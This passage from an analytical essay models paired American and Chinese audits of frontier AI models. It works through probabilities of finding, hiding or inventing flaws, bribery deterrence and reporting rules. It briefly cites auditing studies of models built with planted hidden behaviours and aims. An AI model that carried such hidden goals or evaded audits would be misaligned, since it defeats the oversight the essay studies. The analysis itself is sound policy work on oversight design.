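Governments could replace some of these invented numbers with measurements before signing anything. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted hidden behaviours to test auditing methods. An American and a Chinese team could each search a similar set, mixed with some models without planted behaviours, and compare what they found, what they both missed and their false alarms. The results would depend on the set, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the way a behaviour was planted greatly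 affected how hard it was to detect. A probability of 0.6 may also be too high. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI auditor found one planted aim 13 percent of the time, and pooling many runs raised this to 42 percent, which four fully independent runs would have been enough to reach.

### A home auditor who protects the company

So far both auditors have reported everything they found. Now suppose the American auditor still finds 0.6 but hides half of it, to protect an American company. Alone, it reports only 0.3. An honest Chinese auditor beside it, with a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw, raises this to

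1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72

The rival adds 0.42 here, compared with 0.24 when the American was honest.

A second American auditor could not replace the rival auditor if both Americans felt the same pressure. Suppose each hides the half of all flaws that would most embarrass the US government. Together they would find 0.84 of the flaws but report only 0.42. Hiding half is plausible, since the auditors in Gujarat hid most of the violations they were paid to report.

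Loyalty also changes how the weak pair, which found 0.54, compares with a single auditor. If its American member hides half of what it finds, the pair reports about 0.42, still more than the 0.3 reported by an American who works alone at full effort and hides half. On these numbers, the weak pair does worse than a single home auditor only if the home auditor reports more than about 82 percent of its findings. The case for adding a rival therefore depends more on how far people can trust their existing auditor than on the rival's skill.

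### A rival who hides or invents flaws

The Chinese auditor may have its own reasons to stay silent. Suppose the American is honest, while the Chinese auditor keeps half of its findings for Beijing because they would help with spying or sabotage. The pair reports a given flaw with probability 0.72, up from 0.6 with the American alone. But the probability that Beijing learns of a flaw and nobody at Pellworth does is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. On average, for each extra flaw reported because of the second auditor, there is another that Beijing knows about and Pellworth doesn't. If those hidden flaws are the most dangerous, Pellworth would be safer without the second auditor.

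The Chinese auditor may instead invent flaws. Suppose it accuses a sound model with probability 0.3 rather than 0.05. If either auditor can report a flaw on its own, the probability of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335.

Inventing flaws would also weaken the rival's real warnings. In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 models are flawed, an honest Chinese auditor who reports a flaw when the American reports none would be right 56 percent of the time. If readers know that the Chinese auditor invents flaws this often, the figure falls to 17 percent, slightly below the 20 percent chance they would assign without any audit. An auditor who expects to inspect many companies therefore has some reason to be careful, but one whose government wants to do damage once, in a crisis, has no such reason.

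### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Courts rely on opposed interests when they hear two hostile lawyers. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this succeeds, assuming that the parties provide information others can verify. A well-informed and suspicious reader may not need a second party. If an official in Beijing knows which tests the American auditor ran, and knows that the auditor wants Pellworth to look good, the official can treat any missing result as a bad one. A reader who lacks that knowledge can't do this, but competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for the gap.

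Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate the central condition that whatever the truth is, somebody who knows it must want it known. If Pellworth's model is safe, the American auditor wants to prove it, and if the model would help terrorists, the Chinese auditor might want to prove that. But if the weights can be stolen, the American auditor may want to protect Pellworth's reputation and the Chinese auditor may want to use the flaw. Both then have a reason to keep quiet, even though their governments are rivals.

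Each auditor must also be able to report on the whole company. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug makers, each of which can publish trials only of its own drug. If both publish, each wins 34 percent of consumers. If neither does, each wins 25 percent. But a firm that publishes alone wins 20 percent while its competitor wins 40, so neither publishes. If each could also test the other's drug, both would do so, and consumers would learn everything. An audit in which the American auditor sees only the models and the Chinese auditor sees only the data centres has the same weakness as the trials limited to each firm's own drug.

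*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models people who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. When hiding is costly, adding another informed person makes everyone disclose more, because the other's evidence will probably undo whatever they gained by staying silent. When disclosing is costly, each discloses less, because the other's evidence may correct the reader's belief anyway. The reader can then end up worse off with two informants than with one, even if the two want opposite things. A paired audit should therefore make it easy to report a flaw and heavily penalize auditors caught hiding one. Rules that require weeks of security clearance before a finding can leave the building make reporting harder.

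Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of competition depends most on whether people can lie. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, gave students a number from 1 to 5 that they could reveal or withhold but not change. Higher numbers earned them more if the receiver believed them. With a competitor present, the disclosure rate rose from 25 to 41 percent for 2s and from 71 to 85 percent for 3s.

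In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), people could lie, but bigger lies cost them more. Two senders both knew the truth, and each wanted a third person to make the opposite choice from the one the other wanted. The third person chose wrongly 26.0 percent of the time after hearing both senders, compared with 27.8 percent after hearing one, and the total spent on lying roughly doubled. When the two reports conflicted, the choice was close to random.

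The experiments also differed in that Sheth's senders each had their own number and competed to be chosen, while Albertazzi and colleagues' senders argued about a single fact. But the results fit the theory. If an American and a Chinese auditor contradict each other about a test that nobody can repeat, outsiders may learn almost nothing from either.

### Making a bribe too risky to accept

The company may also try to buy an auditor's silence with money or the promise of future access. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external ones, who are expensive but never collude. They showed that the best contract may send the external auditor at random. They also found that harsher penalties make collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager with more to lose can offer a larger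 bribe. If a Chinese auditor is expensive to admit but very unlikely to collude with Pellworth, occasional surprise visits might achieve much of what a permanent post would.

But perhaps no auditor is beyond temptation. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, showed how two corruptible auditors can police each other. Suppose Pellworth would gain $100 million by hiding a flaw, so it can offer each auditor at most $50 million. The rules punish an auditor whom the other exposes, at a cost equal to $60 million, and pay the one who exposes it $60 million. One auditor's gains, in millions of dollars, are then:

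| | The other auditor reports the flaw | The other auditor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw | 0 | 60 |
| Hides it for a bribe of 50 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Each auditor is better off reporting, whatever the other auditor does. In general, this requires a penalty at least as large as the bribe and a reward larger than the bribe.

The reward could be hard to fund, since hiding a flaw in a leading model might be worth billions. Rivalry could help, because a Chinese auditor's government may already want the flaw exposed and could reward the auditor with a promotion. Rivals are also less likely to agree privately that both will take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly, and their scheme fails if the auditors can communicate.

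However, the model also assumes that both auditors learn the truth without error, that an honest auditor can prove it, and that neither can frame the company. Rivalry makes the last assumption much less safe, and if it fails, the scheme could reward a Chinese auditor for making false accusations with forged evidence.

### Which reporting rule suits which danger

Letting either auditor report protects against one who hides flaws. Requiring both to agree protects against one who invents them, but gives each a veto. A third rule would let either auditor raise an alarm, then have both watch a repeat of the test before anyone publishes. Suppose the repeat confirms 90 percent of real flaws and 5 percent of false alarms. Each cell gives the chance of reporting a real flaw, then the chance of a false alarm on a sound model:

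| | Either may report | Both must agree | Either may report, after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both auditors are honest | 0.84 / 0.098 | 0.36 / 0.003 | 0.76 / 0.005 |
| One hides half of its reports | 0.72 / 0.074 | 0.18 / 0.001 | 0.65 / 0.004 |
| One often invents flaws | 0.84 / 0.335 | 0.36 / 0.015 | 0.76 / 0.017 |

Repeating the test is the best choice when nobody knows which auditor will misbehave. It misses a few real flaws but removes nearly all the false alarms.

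That result depends on a good repeat test. Some claims, such as an estimate of how much AI has sped up a company's research, can't be tested by an experiment that both sides could watch. If the repeat confirmed half of all alarms whether they were true or not, the pair with the inventive rival would report 0.42 of real flaws and 0.17 false alarms, which is worse on both counts than one honest auditor.

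These rules can't be used to catch a rival auditor who reports a flaw only to their own government, because the auditor decides to stay silent before any rule applies. Running the most sensitive tests together would help, because the American auditor would then have the evidence too.

### What a clean report tells each government

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 have a serious flaw. One honest auditor would give a clean report to 80 of the flawed models and 760 of the sound ones, so a clean report lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 20 percent to 80 ÷ 840, or 9.5 percent. If two honest, independent auditors both report finding nothing, the probability falls to 4.2 percent.

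Now suppose each government trusts its own auditor completely and assumes that the other side's auditor hides half of its findings:

| Fear of a serious flaw | Before any audit | After a clean report from the American | After clean reports from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 20% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Beijing | 20% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

The second auditor barely changes Washington's estimate of the remaining risk but cuts Beijing's by more than half. The two governments end up with the same estimate, although neither has come to trust the other's auditor.

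The wording of the report affects these figures. If the auditors could publish only the flaws they both found, a report with no findings might mean that one auditor had found a flaw and the other had blocked its publication. Even a reader who trusted both completely would then put the chance of a flaw at 13.8 percent, higher than after a clean report from one honest auditor. The report should therefore state each auditor's conclusions separately.

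Beijing's estimate also depends on what its auditor could examine. If secrecy rules left the Chinese auditor with only a 0.1 chance of finding the flaw, two clean reports would lower the estimate just from 15.2 to 14.5 percent.
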